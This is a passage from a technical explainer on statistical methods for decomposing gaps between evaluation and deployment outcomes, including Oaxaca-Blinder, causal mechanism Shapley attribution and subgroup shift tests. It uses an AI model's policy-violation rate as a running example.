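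Conversation length is a likely example of a consequence in deployment. Suppose a slow search tool in the real product makes the model's answers worse, and users respond by asking again. Conversations become longer, and longer conversations contain more violations. A developer who includes length in X would count those violations as covariate shift and conclude that users simply have longer conversations. The opening request avoids this problem because the user writes it before the model responds.

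### Equalizing a covariate

Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, ask how much a gap between two groups would shrink if one group's distribution of some covariate became the same as the other's. Answering this doesn't require defining an effect of race. The covariate must be something that policy could conceivably change, but group membership need not be.

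They reanalyzed a survey of American men in which the difference in average log wages between black and white men was −0.41. The covariates were childhood socioeconomic status and scores on a test taken in youth, which they treated as a measure of educational attainment. In the table, confounders are characteristics that affect both the covariate and wages. The percentages come from unrounded figures.

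| Covariate to equalize | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction | Confounders to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood status | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% | Those of childhood status |
| Test scores, among men of the same childhood status | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% | Those of test scores |
| Both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% | Those of both |
| Test scores only | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% | Those of test scores |

The second and fourth rows have nearly the same percentage but describe different interventions. In the second, equalizing scores among men of the same childhood status removes 65% of an already smaller gap and leaves differences in childhood status unchanged. A poor black child would get the test scores of a poor white child, which may also be low. In the fourth, black men as a whole get the same distribution of scores as white men, whatever their background.

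The fourth row also shows how to adjust for a confounder without equalizing it. If s is childhood status and t is the test score, the counterfactual average for black men is

$$
\sum_{s,t} m_{\text{black}}(s,t)\; p_{\text{white}}(t)\; p_{\text{black}}(s),
$$

within each combination of age and the other background characteristics. Test scores come from the white distribution and childhood status from the black one. The average wage $m_{\text{black}}(s,t)$ depends on both, so the formula does not credit test scores with the effect of growing up in a richer family. An analysis that ignored childhood status gave a reduction of 69% instead of 66%, so this particular confounder turned out to matter little. The choice of covariate mattered much more, because equalizing years of education instead of test scores reduced the gap by only 27%.

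An Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition gives the same results under restrictive conditions. The analyst must measure all the confounders of the covariates, and no confounder of a later covariate may be a result of race or of an earlier covariate. If the second condition fails, Jackson and VanderWeele say not to use the ordinary regression formulas, and they supply more general ones. They also warn about the separate terms that Oaxaca-Blinder gives for each covariate. For example, the term for childhood status holds test scores fixed, so it omits any benefit that higher childhood status brings by raising test scores.

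*Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework* (Didden, 2024) compares this approach with mediation analysis and finds that it needs weaker assumptions, because the analyst never has to estimate the effect of group membership, but is less informative, because it does not explain how the gap arose. For western Germany in 2017, Didden estimates that the gender gap in log hourly wages could shrink by up to 86% if women and men had the same distribution of ten characteristics, including full-time work and experience. The estimate does not address how to equalize these characteristics, or whether employers would keep paying the same for each kind of job afterward.

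Under this approach, a developer states which covariate would change and then lists what else affects both it and the outcome. Long conversations may have more violations because the model loses track of its instructions, or because users with bad intentions keep trying. If intentions are the whole reason, a limit on length might only make those users start new conversations. The developer therefore needs some measure of intent before claiming that a limit would help. The same caution applies to equalizing the mix of high-risk and ordinary requests, because the high-risk label may only be correlated with whatever makes the model fail.

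### When deployment outcomes are missing

All these methods require outcomes from both populations. A developer measuring a behavior gap can often get them after release by grading a sample of responses, but the correct answers needed to measure a performance gap may arrive late or never.

Without deployment outcomes, the analyst learns nothing about the conditional part. In the worked example, the counterfactual mean is 1.4%, but the true deployment rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the conditional part could be anything from −1.4 to +98.6 points. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) describe the extreme case in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. Even if the inputs have exactly the same distribution in both populations, the correct answers for those inputs could have changed completely, and the inputs alone would not reveal it.

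Analysts have to assume limits on how the populations can differ. Many assume that the distribution of outcomes given X stays the same, which sets the conditional part to zero. Others assume *label shift*, in which the correct answers become more or less common but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. In an epidemic, for instance, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms don't change.

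Chen and colleagues propose a weaker assumption called *sparse joint shift*. The labels and a few of the features may change together in any way, but the remaining features keep the same distribution among cases with the same label and the same values of those few. With ℓ for the label,

$$
p_E(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{few}}, \ell) = p_D(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{few}}, \ell).
$$

The paper's example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, those who leave still behave like earlier leavers, and those who stay still behave like earlier stayers. Neither of the standard assumptions covers this case.

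A hypothetical example from a single state shows how the assumption can replace missing labels. In the old data, 20% of customers left. Half of the leavers and 10% of the stayers had contacted customer support, or 18% of all customers. In the new data, 26% have contacted support. If c is the new share of leavers, then 0.5c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.26, which gives c = 40%. Suppose the model is wrong about 30% of leavers and 5% of stayers. The analyst can then calculate, without any new labels, that the model's error rate has risen from 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%.

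The calculation works only because leavers and stayers differ in how often they contact support. If 30% of each group did, the new figure would be the same whatever c was. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, which also covers the harder case where the analyst doesn't know which features shifted. The condition can hold only if no more than half of the features shifted. On real datasets with naturally occurring shifts, their method reduced the error in estimating performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

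That is a best case, and the assumption may still be wrong. If the company had added a support button to its app, more stayers would contact support and the analyst would mistake them for leavers. Unlabeled data can sometimes refute the assumption. For example, if 60% of customers had contacted support, no value of c between 0 and 1 would fit. But a good fit can't confirm the assumption, because the same inputs are consistent with many other relationships between inputs and labels. Even a modest sample of labeled deployment cases is therefore a valuable check.

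### How strong would an unrecorded covariate have to be?

With outcomes from both populations, the analyst can at least use *sensitivity analysis* to estimate how large a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Cai and colleagues point out that the unrecorded confounding it measures in causal studies is analogous to conditional shift in prediction. Jackson and VanderWeele call for such methods in their setting because their results depend on having measured the confounders.

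The formula for hidden covariate shift gives a simple bound. Suppose the developer has not recorded severity, but believes that in testing a severe request is 8 points more likely to produce a violation than a mild one if it is high-risk, and 4 points more likely if it is ordinary. Let δ be the largest plausible difference between the populations in the share of severe requests, within either kind. Hidden severity can then account for at most

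$$
0.1 \times 8\delta + 0.9 \times 4\delta = 4.4\,\delta \text{ points}
$$

of the conditional part, where 0.1 and 0.9 are the shares of the two kinds of request in deployment.

| Largest difference in the share of severe requests (δ) | Most that severity could explain | Least conditional shift that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 0.44 | +0.76 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.88 | +0.32 |
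| 27 percentage points | 1.2 | 0 |
| 30 percentage points | 1.32 | −0.12 |

The model's behavior given the request must therefore have become worse on average, unless the share of severe requests differs by at least 27 percentage points for one of the two kinds. The developer can estimate the 8 and the 4 before release by grading the severity of the test prompts, and then has to guess only the difference in shares. If nobody has thought of the covariate, the developer has to guess all three numbers.

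Recorded covariates can help the developer judge whether a value of δ is plausible. In the example, the share of high-risk requests differs between testing and deployment by 50 percentage points. A hidden difference of 27 points would be unremarkable by comparison, so the developer should not yet conclude from the +1.2 that the model behaves worse in use. The developer could check with little effort by grading the severity of a few hundred real requests.

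## How can a gap be attributed to separate causal mechanisms?

The two-part split treats all the covariates as one block. Separating a change in users' topics from a change in the length of their conversations requires knowing which variables affect which others. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, illustrate this with a model that predicts Y as b times X and has the squared error as its loss. The data could come from either of two processes:

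- *Y causes X.* Y varies around some average, and X is Y plus random noise. For example, Y could be the severity of a disease and X a symptom score.
- *X causes Y.* X varies around some average, and Y is X plus random noise. For example, X could be exposure to a pollutant and Y lung damage.

Suppose the average of the cause changes from $\mu_E$ in evaluation to $\mu_D$ in deployment and nothing else changes. With variances of 1, the average loss rises by $(1-b)^2(\mu_D^2-\mu_E^2)$ under both processes. If b is 0.5 and the average goes from 0 to 2, the rise is 1.0. We must attribute all of it to the distribution of Y under the first process and to the distribution of X under the second.

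Even the full data do not show the causal direction here, because data from the disease process also fit an explanation in which X causes Y. Under that explanation, the average of X rises from 0 to 2, and the average Y at each X rises from X/2 to X/2 + 1. The model predicts X/2, so the change in X adds no loss, and the change in Y given X accounts for the whole 1.0 increase. The two-part split gives the same numbers, zero for covariate shift and +1.0 for conditional shift. These numbers are arithmetically correct, but an analyst who read them causally would look for a change in how symptoms lead to disease, when in fact severe disease had become more common.

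*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proves that the causal direction can still be recovered if only one of the two true distributions changed, because assuming the wrong direction then makes both appear to change, as they do here. But we cannot confirm from the data that only one changed, and releasing a model usually changes many things at once.

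### Mechanisms as players in a game

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and no loops. The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*. The graph divides the joint distribution of the variables into one factor for each:

$$
P(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(v_i \mid \text{parents}_i).
$$

Each factor is a *mechanism* that may differ between evaluation and deployment. In the earlier example with mild and severe requests, suppose the kind of request affects its severity, and both affect whether the response violates the policy. The three mechanisms are then the mix of request kinds, the severity given the kind, and the violation rate given both.

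Zhang and colleagues treat the mechanisms as players in a cooperative game. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the graph and list its mechanisms.
2. For each set S of mechanisms, called a *coalition*, consider a hybrid population in which those mechanisms are as in deployment and the rest are as in evaluation.
3. Define the coalition's value, v(S), as the average outcome in the hybrid population minus the average in evaluation.
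4. Estimate this value by reweighting evaluation cases.
5. Combine the values into one contribution for each mechanism.

For step 4, the weight of a case is a product with one ratio for each mechanism in the coalition:

$$
w_i = \frac{P(D\mid v_i,\text{parents}_i)}{P(E\mid v_i,\text{parents}_i)} \bigg/ \frac{P(D\mid \text{parents}_i)}{P(E\mid \text{parents}_i)} .
$$

The ratio can be estimated with two classifiers that predict whether a request came from deployment or evaluation, one using the variable and its parents and the other using only the parents. The ratio is the first classifier's odds of deployment divided by the second's. For example, if 1,000 requests from each population include 75 severe high-risk requests from deployment and 225 from evaluation, the odds that such a request came from deployment are 75/225, or 1/3. Among all high-risk requests, the odds are 100/600, or 1/6.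 The ratio is therefore 2, which is correct because severe requests make up 75% of high-risk requests in deployment and 37.5% in evaluation.

Step 5 uses Shapley values. The contribution of mechanism i is

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],
$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the mechanisms in S change before i. The Shapley value is thus the average effect of changing mechanism i over every order.

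In the severity example, the violation rate given kind and severity is the same in both populations. Changing that mechanism therefore has no effect, whatever order the mechanisms are changed in, so its contribution is zero and the gap comes from the other two.

| Mechanisms as in deployment | Violation rate | Value, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 0 |
| Mix of kinds | 1.4% | −2.0 |
| Severity given kind | 5.6% | +2.2 |
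| Both | 2.6% | −0.8 |

Changing the mix contributes −2.0 points if it comes first and −0.8 − 2.2 = −3.0 if it comes second, for an average of −2.5. Changing the severity contributes +2.2 if it comes first and +1.2 if it comes second, for an average of +1.7. Kitagawa's two-part version gave the same figures when severity was unrecorded, but the +1.7 is now attributed to the requests, and the model's behavior given the request contributes nothing.

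The contributions always add up to the gap. A mechanism's contribution is zero if the mechanism is the same in both populations, or if changing it never affects the average outcome. Swapping the two populations reverses the sign of every contribution.

### Tests with known and unknown causes

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on changes they had made, so they knew which mechanisms had shifted. They generated 20,000 cases and trained a logistic regression that was 87% accurate. The model relied mainly on a feature that revealed a background attribute correlated with the label. When they altered both another feature and the link between the attribute and the label, the method attributed the lost accuracy to the link alone. This was reasonable because the model made little use of the other feature.

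A second test used images of handwritten digits whose color usually agreed with the label, then changed how often the two agreed. A standard network lost accuracy, and the method attributed all of the loss to the mechanism for color. A network trained to do well on its worst group of images relied much less on color, and the method attributed almost no loss to that mechanism.

A third test used a generative model that produced face photographs from nine attributes. The researchers changed between one and six attribute mechanisms at random and checked whether the largest contributions belonged to the changed ones. The average scores for one to six changes were 100%, 72%, 90%, 85%, 93% and 91%. Picking six of the nine mechanisms at random would get two-thirds of them right on average, which makes the last score less impressive. But some apparent mistakes may be correct, since a change that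 doesn't affect the model should be assigned no contribution.

The method also guided a repair to a model trained on hospital data. The researchers trained the model to predict deaths in intensive care in the American Midwest, deliberately leaving out many older patients, and applied it to 250 patients in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8% and reduced the drop between regions by 36.6%. This approach worked better than retraining on the few southern patients or on the two datasets combined. The result supports the attribution to age, but the researchers had no known answer against which to check the other 70%.

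For tumor images from five hospitals, the graph had only two mechanisms, the images and the labels given the images. The method attributed most of the lost accuracy to the images. With only two mechanisms, the method is equivalent to the two-part split averaged over both orders of changing them.

Estimates of each mechanism's contribution can be very inaccurate when samples are small. In a simulation where the true contributions of two mechanisms were −0.06 and +0.17, the typical error in estimating the second was about 0.18 with 1,000 cases, about as large as the contribution itself, and 0.04 with 50,000.

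Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) found similar uncertainty in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They applied the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four centers and seven annotators. Performance was scored by how well two outlines overlap, and the table shows the average contribution to the change in this score, along with the spread of that contribution.

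| What changed | Contribution of annotation | Contribution of scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Imaging center | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both rows, the larger average is the expected one, but every spread is larger than its average, so a hospital could not rely on the ranking for a single comparison.

### Changes in distributions and changes in averages

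Zhang and colleagues built on Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), who asked in *Why did the distribution change?* which mechanisms account for a change in the data themselves. They measured the change with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For the joint distribution, it splits exactly:

$$
\text{KL}(P_D \,\|\, P_E) = \sum_i \text{KL}\bigl(P_D(v_i\mid\text{parents}_i)\,\|\,P_E(v_i\mid\text{parents}_i)\bigr),
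$$

where each term is an average over the parents' values in deployment. No order of changes is needed. However, the terms measure how much each mechanism changed, not what the change did to performance. In the severity example they are 0.55 for the mix of kinds and 0.21 for severity. Both are positive, although the first change lowered the violation rate and the second raised it. A feature that the model ignores could have the largest term of all.

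Budhathoki and colleagues also give a version for the average of a single variable, which does use Shapley values. This version can split a behavior gap directly if the variable is whether a response violates the policy. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to a model's loss.

The estimates still depend on fitted models. Zhang and colleagues use only weights, while *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines weights with regressions. For each explanatory variable in the causal order, the analyst fits a regression and a set of weights. The estimate is correct in large samples if at least one of the two is correct at each step, and which one is correct can vary between steps. This extends the double robustness described earlier to a chain of mechanisms.

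They tested it in 1,000 simulations with three mechanisms and 1,000 cases from each population. The table shows the average absolute error in the estimated contribution of the outcome mechanism.

| Models used | Regressions only | Weights only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Regressions wrong | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Weights wrong | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
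| Both wrong | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Boosted trees for both | 0.041 | 0.079 | 0.041 |

The last row is a reason to prefer the combined estimator to the one used by Zhang and colleagues, who also estimated their weights with boosted trees. But the combined estimator can still fail when its regressions and weights are both wrong, and it still requires overlap, the right causal order and no hidden common causes.

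The 2021 and 2024 studies both applied their methods to the pay gap between American men and women, using the same graph, in which education affects occupation and both affect pay. Using census data from 1994, Budhathoki and colleagues attributed nearly all of the difference in who earned over $50,000 a year to the distribution of occupation given education, and almost none to the distribution of income given education and occupation.

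Quintas-Martinez and colleagues found nearly the reverse in hourly wages from 2015. Women earned $7.91 less per hour than men, and most of the gap came from differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. Women's education narrowed the gap, but differences in occupation between men and women with the same education widened it by slightly more. The two studies differ in year, outcome and estimator, so the contradiction can't be attributed to any one of these, but it shows that studies using the same graph can reach different results.

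### Whether some orders are impossible

In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) object to Shapley values because they average over every order in which variables could be changed, including orders that cannot happen. If an online shop's prices affect how many units it sells, they argue, the price change has to come first. Their method therefore changes each cause before its effects. In their simulations, the two approaches agreed when only price changed, and theirs came closer to the true contributions when both price and units sold changed.

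These simulations can't show that the causal order is the right one, because the researchers used that order to define the true contributions. The researchers also seem to confuse the order of the variables with the order in which mechanisms change. If mechanisms can change independently, they can change in any order. For example, every request has a kind before it has a severity, but users could start sending more severe requests of each kind in June and change the mix of kinds in July.

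The causal order is still a reasonable convention, like using evaluation as the reference population. In the severity example, it gives −2.0 for the mix and +1.2 for severity. It also takes far less computation, because ten mechanisms have 1,024 coalitions but a single order needs only ten successive changes.

### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

Zhang and colleagues tested a reversed graph on data in which only the distribution of Y given X had changed. The method attributed the loss to both of the reversed graph's mechanisms instead of one. They suggest that such a result may still be meaningful, only less concise. In the disease example, however, the wrong graph attributes the whole loss to one mechanism, just as the right graph does, so attributing the loss to a single mechanism is no evidence that the graph is correct.

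Engineers know some of the causal links in a deployed system because they built it, and *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes recording them in a map of the system. The map needs to include the data pipeline because, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, a pipeline fault and a change in the population can affect the same recorded features. When nobody can justify a causal graph, methods such as *ShapShift* (2026) can still divide a gap among subgroups.

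Leaving severity out of the graph would again make the model's own behavior appear to have changed. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) describes how a change in a hidden common cause can also make several recorded mechanisms appear to change together when none of them did. For example, if users' intentions affect both the severity of requests and the length of conversations, an influx of malicious users would make both mechanisms appear to change. Seeing mechanisms repeatedly change together across many populations can expose such a cause, but a developer comparing one test with one deployment can see this happen only once.

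Mechanisms also don't change independently when users react to the model, for instance by rewording requests that it has started to refuse. A hybrid population with the new refusals and the old wording might never exist, but Shapley values would still give it weight.

### Effects that cancel in the average

Even with a correct graph and unlimited data, a Shapley value can hide effects of opposite sign, as averaging over two reference populations can. Suppose conversations are longer in deployment, and the product also repeats its safety instructions at every turn. Without the repetition, longer conversations raise the violation rate by 2 points because the instructions influence the model less as the conversation goes on. With it, they lower the rate by 2 points because the model has more chances to redirect the user. The Shapley value for length averages these two effects to zero, the same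 value as for a mechanism that never changed. A developer would not learn from it that longer conversations could raise the violation rate if the repeated instructions were removed.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) explains that individual Shapley values can't represent such interactions and describes extended versions that add terms for them. For two mechanisms, the added term is the interaction from Kitagawa's three-part version. In the example with repeated instructions, it is −2 − 2 = −4 points, which reveals the problem. Three mechanisms have only eight coalitions, so a developer can publish all eight values alongside the averages.

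## Which covariates and subgroups account for the gap when the causal structure is unknown?

A developer who records thirty features of each request can rarely justify a causal graph of them all. The Oaxaca-Blinder formula can divide a gap among covariates without such a graph, because both of its parts are sums over covariates. Covariate j contributes $(\mu_{D,j}-\mu_{E,j})\,\beta_{E,j}$ to the covariate part and $\mu_{D,j}\,(\beta_{D,j}-\beta_{E,j})$ to the conditional part. The conditional part also includes a *constant*, the difference between the two intercepts. Economists call this division by covariate a *detailed decomposition*. The conditional terms have a well-known defect, which some more flexible methods share.

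### The left-out category

A regression with an intercept can't include an indicator for every category of a covariate, because the indicators add up to 1, which duplicates the intercept. The analyst leaves one category out, and each remaining coefficient measures a difference from that category. *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999) shows that the contribution of a set of categories to the conditional part depends on which category the analyst leaves out.

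*A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Yun, 2003) illustrates this with two groups of workers, A and B, and three categories, using log wages as the outcome.

| Category | Share of A | Log wage in A | Share of B | Log wage in B | Difference in log wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.7 | 50% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.9 | 40% | 0.1 | +0.8 |
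| All | 100% | 0.76 | 100% | 0.61 | +0.15 |

With B as the reference population, the gap of +0.15 splits into −0.12 for covariate shift and +0.27 for conditional shift, whichever category the analyst leaves out. But the +0.27 divides differently between the constant and the categories:

| Left-out category | Constant | Categories | Conditional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.47 | +0.27 |
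| 2 | −0.30 | +0.57 | +0.27 |
| 3 | +0.80 | −0.53 | +0.27 |
| Average of the three | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.27 |

The constant is always the wage difference in the left-out category, and the categories account for the rest. From the same data, an analyst could report that the categories widen the gap by 0.57 or narrow it by 0.53, depending on which one they leave out. The problem can occur with only two categories. In the first worked example, the kind of request contributes +0.2 points to the conditional part if the developer leaves out ordinary requests, and −1.8 points if the developer leaves out high-risk ones.

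Yun's solution, shown in the last row of the table, averages the results over every left-out category. The analyst can compute it from a single regression by subtracting the average coefficient from each coefficient and adding that average to the intercept. This *normalization* gives everyone the same answer for a given list of categories, but the answer depends on the list. Suppose the analyst splits category 3 into two halves with the same wages. The average difference is now (−0.2 − 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.275, so the contribution of the categories falls from +0.17 to about zero, although nobody's wage has changed. Weighting the average by the categories' shares in group A would prevent this, but the categories' contribution would then always be zero. *A new outlook on identification in detailed wage decompositions* finds important drawbacks in another widely used normalization and argues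 that the whole problem comes from misinterpreting the model.

Continuous covariates have the same problem because their zero point is often arbitrary. In the blood-pressure example, the conditional part with K as the reference was +0.4. The formula divides this into +10.4 for the constant and 25 × (1.0 − 1.4) = −10.0 for BMI. If the analyst records BMI as the number of units above 25, the constant contributes +0.4 and BMI contributes nothing. Since a continuous variable has infinitely many possible zero points, Yun sees no way to fix this and recommends following the field's convention.

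Oaxaca and Ransom show that the choice of left-out category doesn't change a set of categories' total contribution to the covariate part, although it does change the terms for individual categories. For the conditional part, an analyst can avoid depending on that choice by reporting the difference within each category times that category's share. In Yun's example, these products are −0.04, −0.09 and +0.40, which add up to +0.27. They show where the conditional part arises, but only for one way of sorting the cases. If a developer sorts requests once by topic and again by type of user, each list of products adds up to the whole conditional part, so the two lists can't be used to divide it between topic and user type.

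### Breaking up a nonlinear model

Machine-learning researchers have ways to write any prediction function as a constant, plus one term for each covariate, plus interactions, and these terms could replace the linear ones. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows that two common methods fail a simple requirement, that every conditional contribution should be zero if outcomes given the covariates are identical in both populations.

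*Functional ANOVA* defines its terms so that each averages zero over the population's own covariates. Suppose the average outcome is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ in both populations, and the covariates are independent. Both covariates average zero in evaluation, but $x_1$ averages μ in deployment. The gap is therefore μ, all from covariate shift. Functional ANOVA still gives different terms for the two populations. The last column shows the difference between these terms, averaged over evaluation cases.

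| Term | Evaluation | Deployment | Apparent conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | μ | +μ |
| Covariate 1 | $x_1$ | $x_1-\mu$ | −μ |
| Covariate 2 | $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is correctly zero, but an analyst reading the row for covariate 1 would conclude that the model had started responding to it differently. The cause is again an arbitrary zero point, because functional ANOVA measures $x_1$ from 0 in one population and from μ in the other. Ordinary Oaxaca-Blinder would get this example right, because the intercepts and slopes are the same in both populations.

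*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) adds up how much the prediction changes as one covariate increases in small steps, averaging over the others. Quintero and colleagues show how it fails when $f(x) = x_1x_2$ in both populations. Raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the prediction by $x_2$, which averages zero in evaluation and $\mu$ in deployment. The ALE of $x_1$ is therefore zero in evaluation and $\mu x_1$ in deployment. Since $x_1$ averages 1 in evaluation, covariate 1 appears to have a conditional contribution of $\mu$, which other terms cancel in the total.

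Such cases are not rare. For a sum of separate functions of independent covariates, functional ANOVA avoids the error only if each function has the same average in both populations. For discrete covariates, the researchers prove that, under smoothness conditions, a decomposition must ignore how common each value is to always avoid this error. An older version of functional ANOVA does this by giving every possible input equal weight, but it then relies on predictions for combinations of covariates that never occur, where a flexible model may be badly wrong.

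An analyst could also decompose both models using one common distribution, such as the combined sample. Identical functions would then have identical terms, so this error could not occur. The contributions would still depend on the distribution chosen, much as they depend on the omitted category in a regression.

### Scoring how well a covariate explains the pattern

In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) ask how well a change involving only a few covariates would reproduce the whole pattern of performance changes, instead of trying to divide the conditional part into points.

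Their method begins with totals. The analyst sorts the covariates into *baseline variables*, such as a patient's age and sex, and *conditional covariates*, such as diagnoses. Let $M_{DEE}$ be the average outcome if the baseline variables were distributed as in deployment, while the conditional covariates given the baseline, and the outcomes given both, were as in evaluation. The gap is then

$$
\underbrace{M_{DEE}-M_{EEE}}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{M_{DDE}-M_{DEE}}_{\text{conditional covariates}} + \underbrace{M_{DDD}-M_{DDE}}_{\text{outcome}} .
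$$

The baseline and conditional-covariate terms together make up covariate shift, and the outcome term is conditional shift. In the example with mild and severe requests, if the kind of request is the baseline and severity is the conditional covariate, the baseline term is −2.0, the conditional-covariate term is +1.2 and the outcome term is 0.

The next step scores each set of covariates s. Let δ(x) again be the conditional difference among cases with covariates x, and let $\delta_s(x)$ be the difference that would occur if outcomes had changed only in a way that depends on s. The score is

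$$
v(s) = 1 - \frac{\sum_x p_D(x)\,\bigl[\delta_s(x)-\delta(x)\bigr]^2}{\sum_x p_D(x)\,\delta(x)^2} .
$$

The score is 1 if the candidate change reproduces every difference exactly and 0 if it does no better than assuming no change. In the first worked example, the violation rate rose by 3 points on high-risk requests and by 1 point on ordinary ones. A candidate that raises it by 1.2 points on every request matches the average change but scores 1 − 0.36/1.8 = 0.8, because it misses the difference between the two kinds of request. The conditional-covariate term has a similar score, based on the changes within each baseline group. Shapley values then turn the scores for sets of covariates into one score per covariate.

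Squaring the differences prevents changes in opposite directions from canceling, as they did in some of the earlier averages. However, the resulting scores have no sign and are not measured in points. A developer could learn that conversation length explains most of the variation in how the violation rate changed, but not how many violations it added. The method also can't score the baseline variables, because it needs them to define the groups whose changes it compares.

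Without a causal graph, the analyst has to assume what a change limited to a few covariates would look like. For a shift in the covariates, Feng and colleagues assume that the chosen covariates come before the others, so the chosen ones shift to their deployment distribution and the others depend on them as they did in evaluation. For a shift in the outcome, such as hospital readmission, they let its new probability depend only on its old probability, the baseline variables and the chosen covariates. They include the old probability because ignoring the other covariates would produce an apparent change even if nothing had changed.

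A wrong guess should get a low score if it fits the data badly. In one simulation, one covariate affected another and only the distribution of the cause had shifted. The proposed method correctly scored the cause higher than the effect. A comparison of averages, Oaxaca-Blinder and an earlier method based on Shapley values all ranked the effect higher. This is encouraging, although the true shift had exactly the form that the proposed method assumes.

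### Uncertainty and two real gaps

The scores require models of outcomes and weights, and inserting machine-learning estimates directly into the formulas introduces bias. Feng and colleagues add corrections similar to those in doubly robust estimation. In their simulations, the corrected 90% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time as samples grew, while the uncorrected ones did not. With 31 covariates there are about two billion possible sets, but the analyst only needs to score a random sample of them, with the number of sampled sets growing in proportion to the number of cases.

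The method was applied to a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. The model was 70% accurate for the hospital's general patients but only 53% accurate for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from covariate shift. Comparing averages did little to narrow down the cause, because nearly all the variables differed significantly between the two groups. The method gave high scores to only two of the 16 diagnoses, a drug-induced or toxic condition and a mental or substance use disorder in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

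The data could not establish which of the two diagnoses mattered more. Each group had 3,750 cases, but in the published version of the paper, Singh, Xia and colleagues report fitting the models on 80% of them and using only the remaining 20% for the decomposition.

In a second study, a neural network trained on data from Nebraska predicted whether people had public health insurance. It was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% accurate in Louisiana. This time most of the drop came from the outcome term, and income had by far the highest score. The researchers suggest that the cost of living may differ between the states, so that the same income means different things. This is a guess, and a high score could equally reflect a covariate missing from the data or a difference in how the states measure something.

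### Searching for a subgroup with a large decline

Singh and colleagues note that estimating such scores generally takes large datasets. Their method, SHIFT, replaces the estimates with yes-or-no tests. It first tests whether any sizable subgroup does much worse in deployment. If so, it tests which small sets of covariates could account for the decline.

The analyst chooses the smallest subgroup worth detecting, expressed as a share ε of each population, and the largest tolerable decline in performance, τ. The outcome is the error rate. In the table, $E_D[\,\cdot \mid A]$ is an average over deployment cases in subgroup A, $E_E$ is the corresponding average over evaluation cases, and $E_s$ and $m_s$ describe a change that involves only the covariates in s. Each null hypothesis must hold for every subgroup larger than ε.

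| Null hypothesis in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift raises no subgroup's error rate by more than τ | $E_D[m_E \mid A]-E_E[m_E \mid A]\le\tau$ |
| Conditional shift raises no subgroup's error rate by more than τ | $E_D[m_D-m_E \mid A]\le\tau$ |
| A covariate shift in s accounts for each subgroup's decline, to within τ | $E_D[m_E \mid A]-E_s[m_E \mid A]\le\tau$ |
| A conditional shift in s accounts for each subgroup's decline, to within τ | $E_D[m_D-m_s \mid A]\le\tau$ |

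The same hypotheses apply to the first worked example if Y is whether a response violates the policy. With τ at 2 points and ε at 5%, the average conditional shift of +1.2 points is tolerable, but the shift of +3 points for high-risk requests is not, so the second hypothesis is false.

Nobody can test every subgroup, so SHIFT divides the data in two. It uses one half to fit models and find the subgroup with the worst apparent decline, and the other half to test whether that subgroup's decline exceeds τ. Testing on the same half would exaggerate the decline, because a search for the worst subgroup also picks up noise.

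The choice of subgroup can also create a decline. Suppose users write longer requests in deployment, length has no effect on errors, and the subgroup contains requests that are either short or severe. The subgroup then includes fewer short requests, so severe requests make up a larger share of it and its error rate rises, even though severe requests are no more common overall. Singh and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping features that are uncorrelated with errors before testing for covariate shift.

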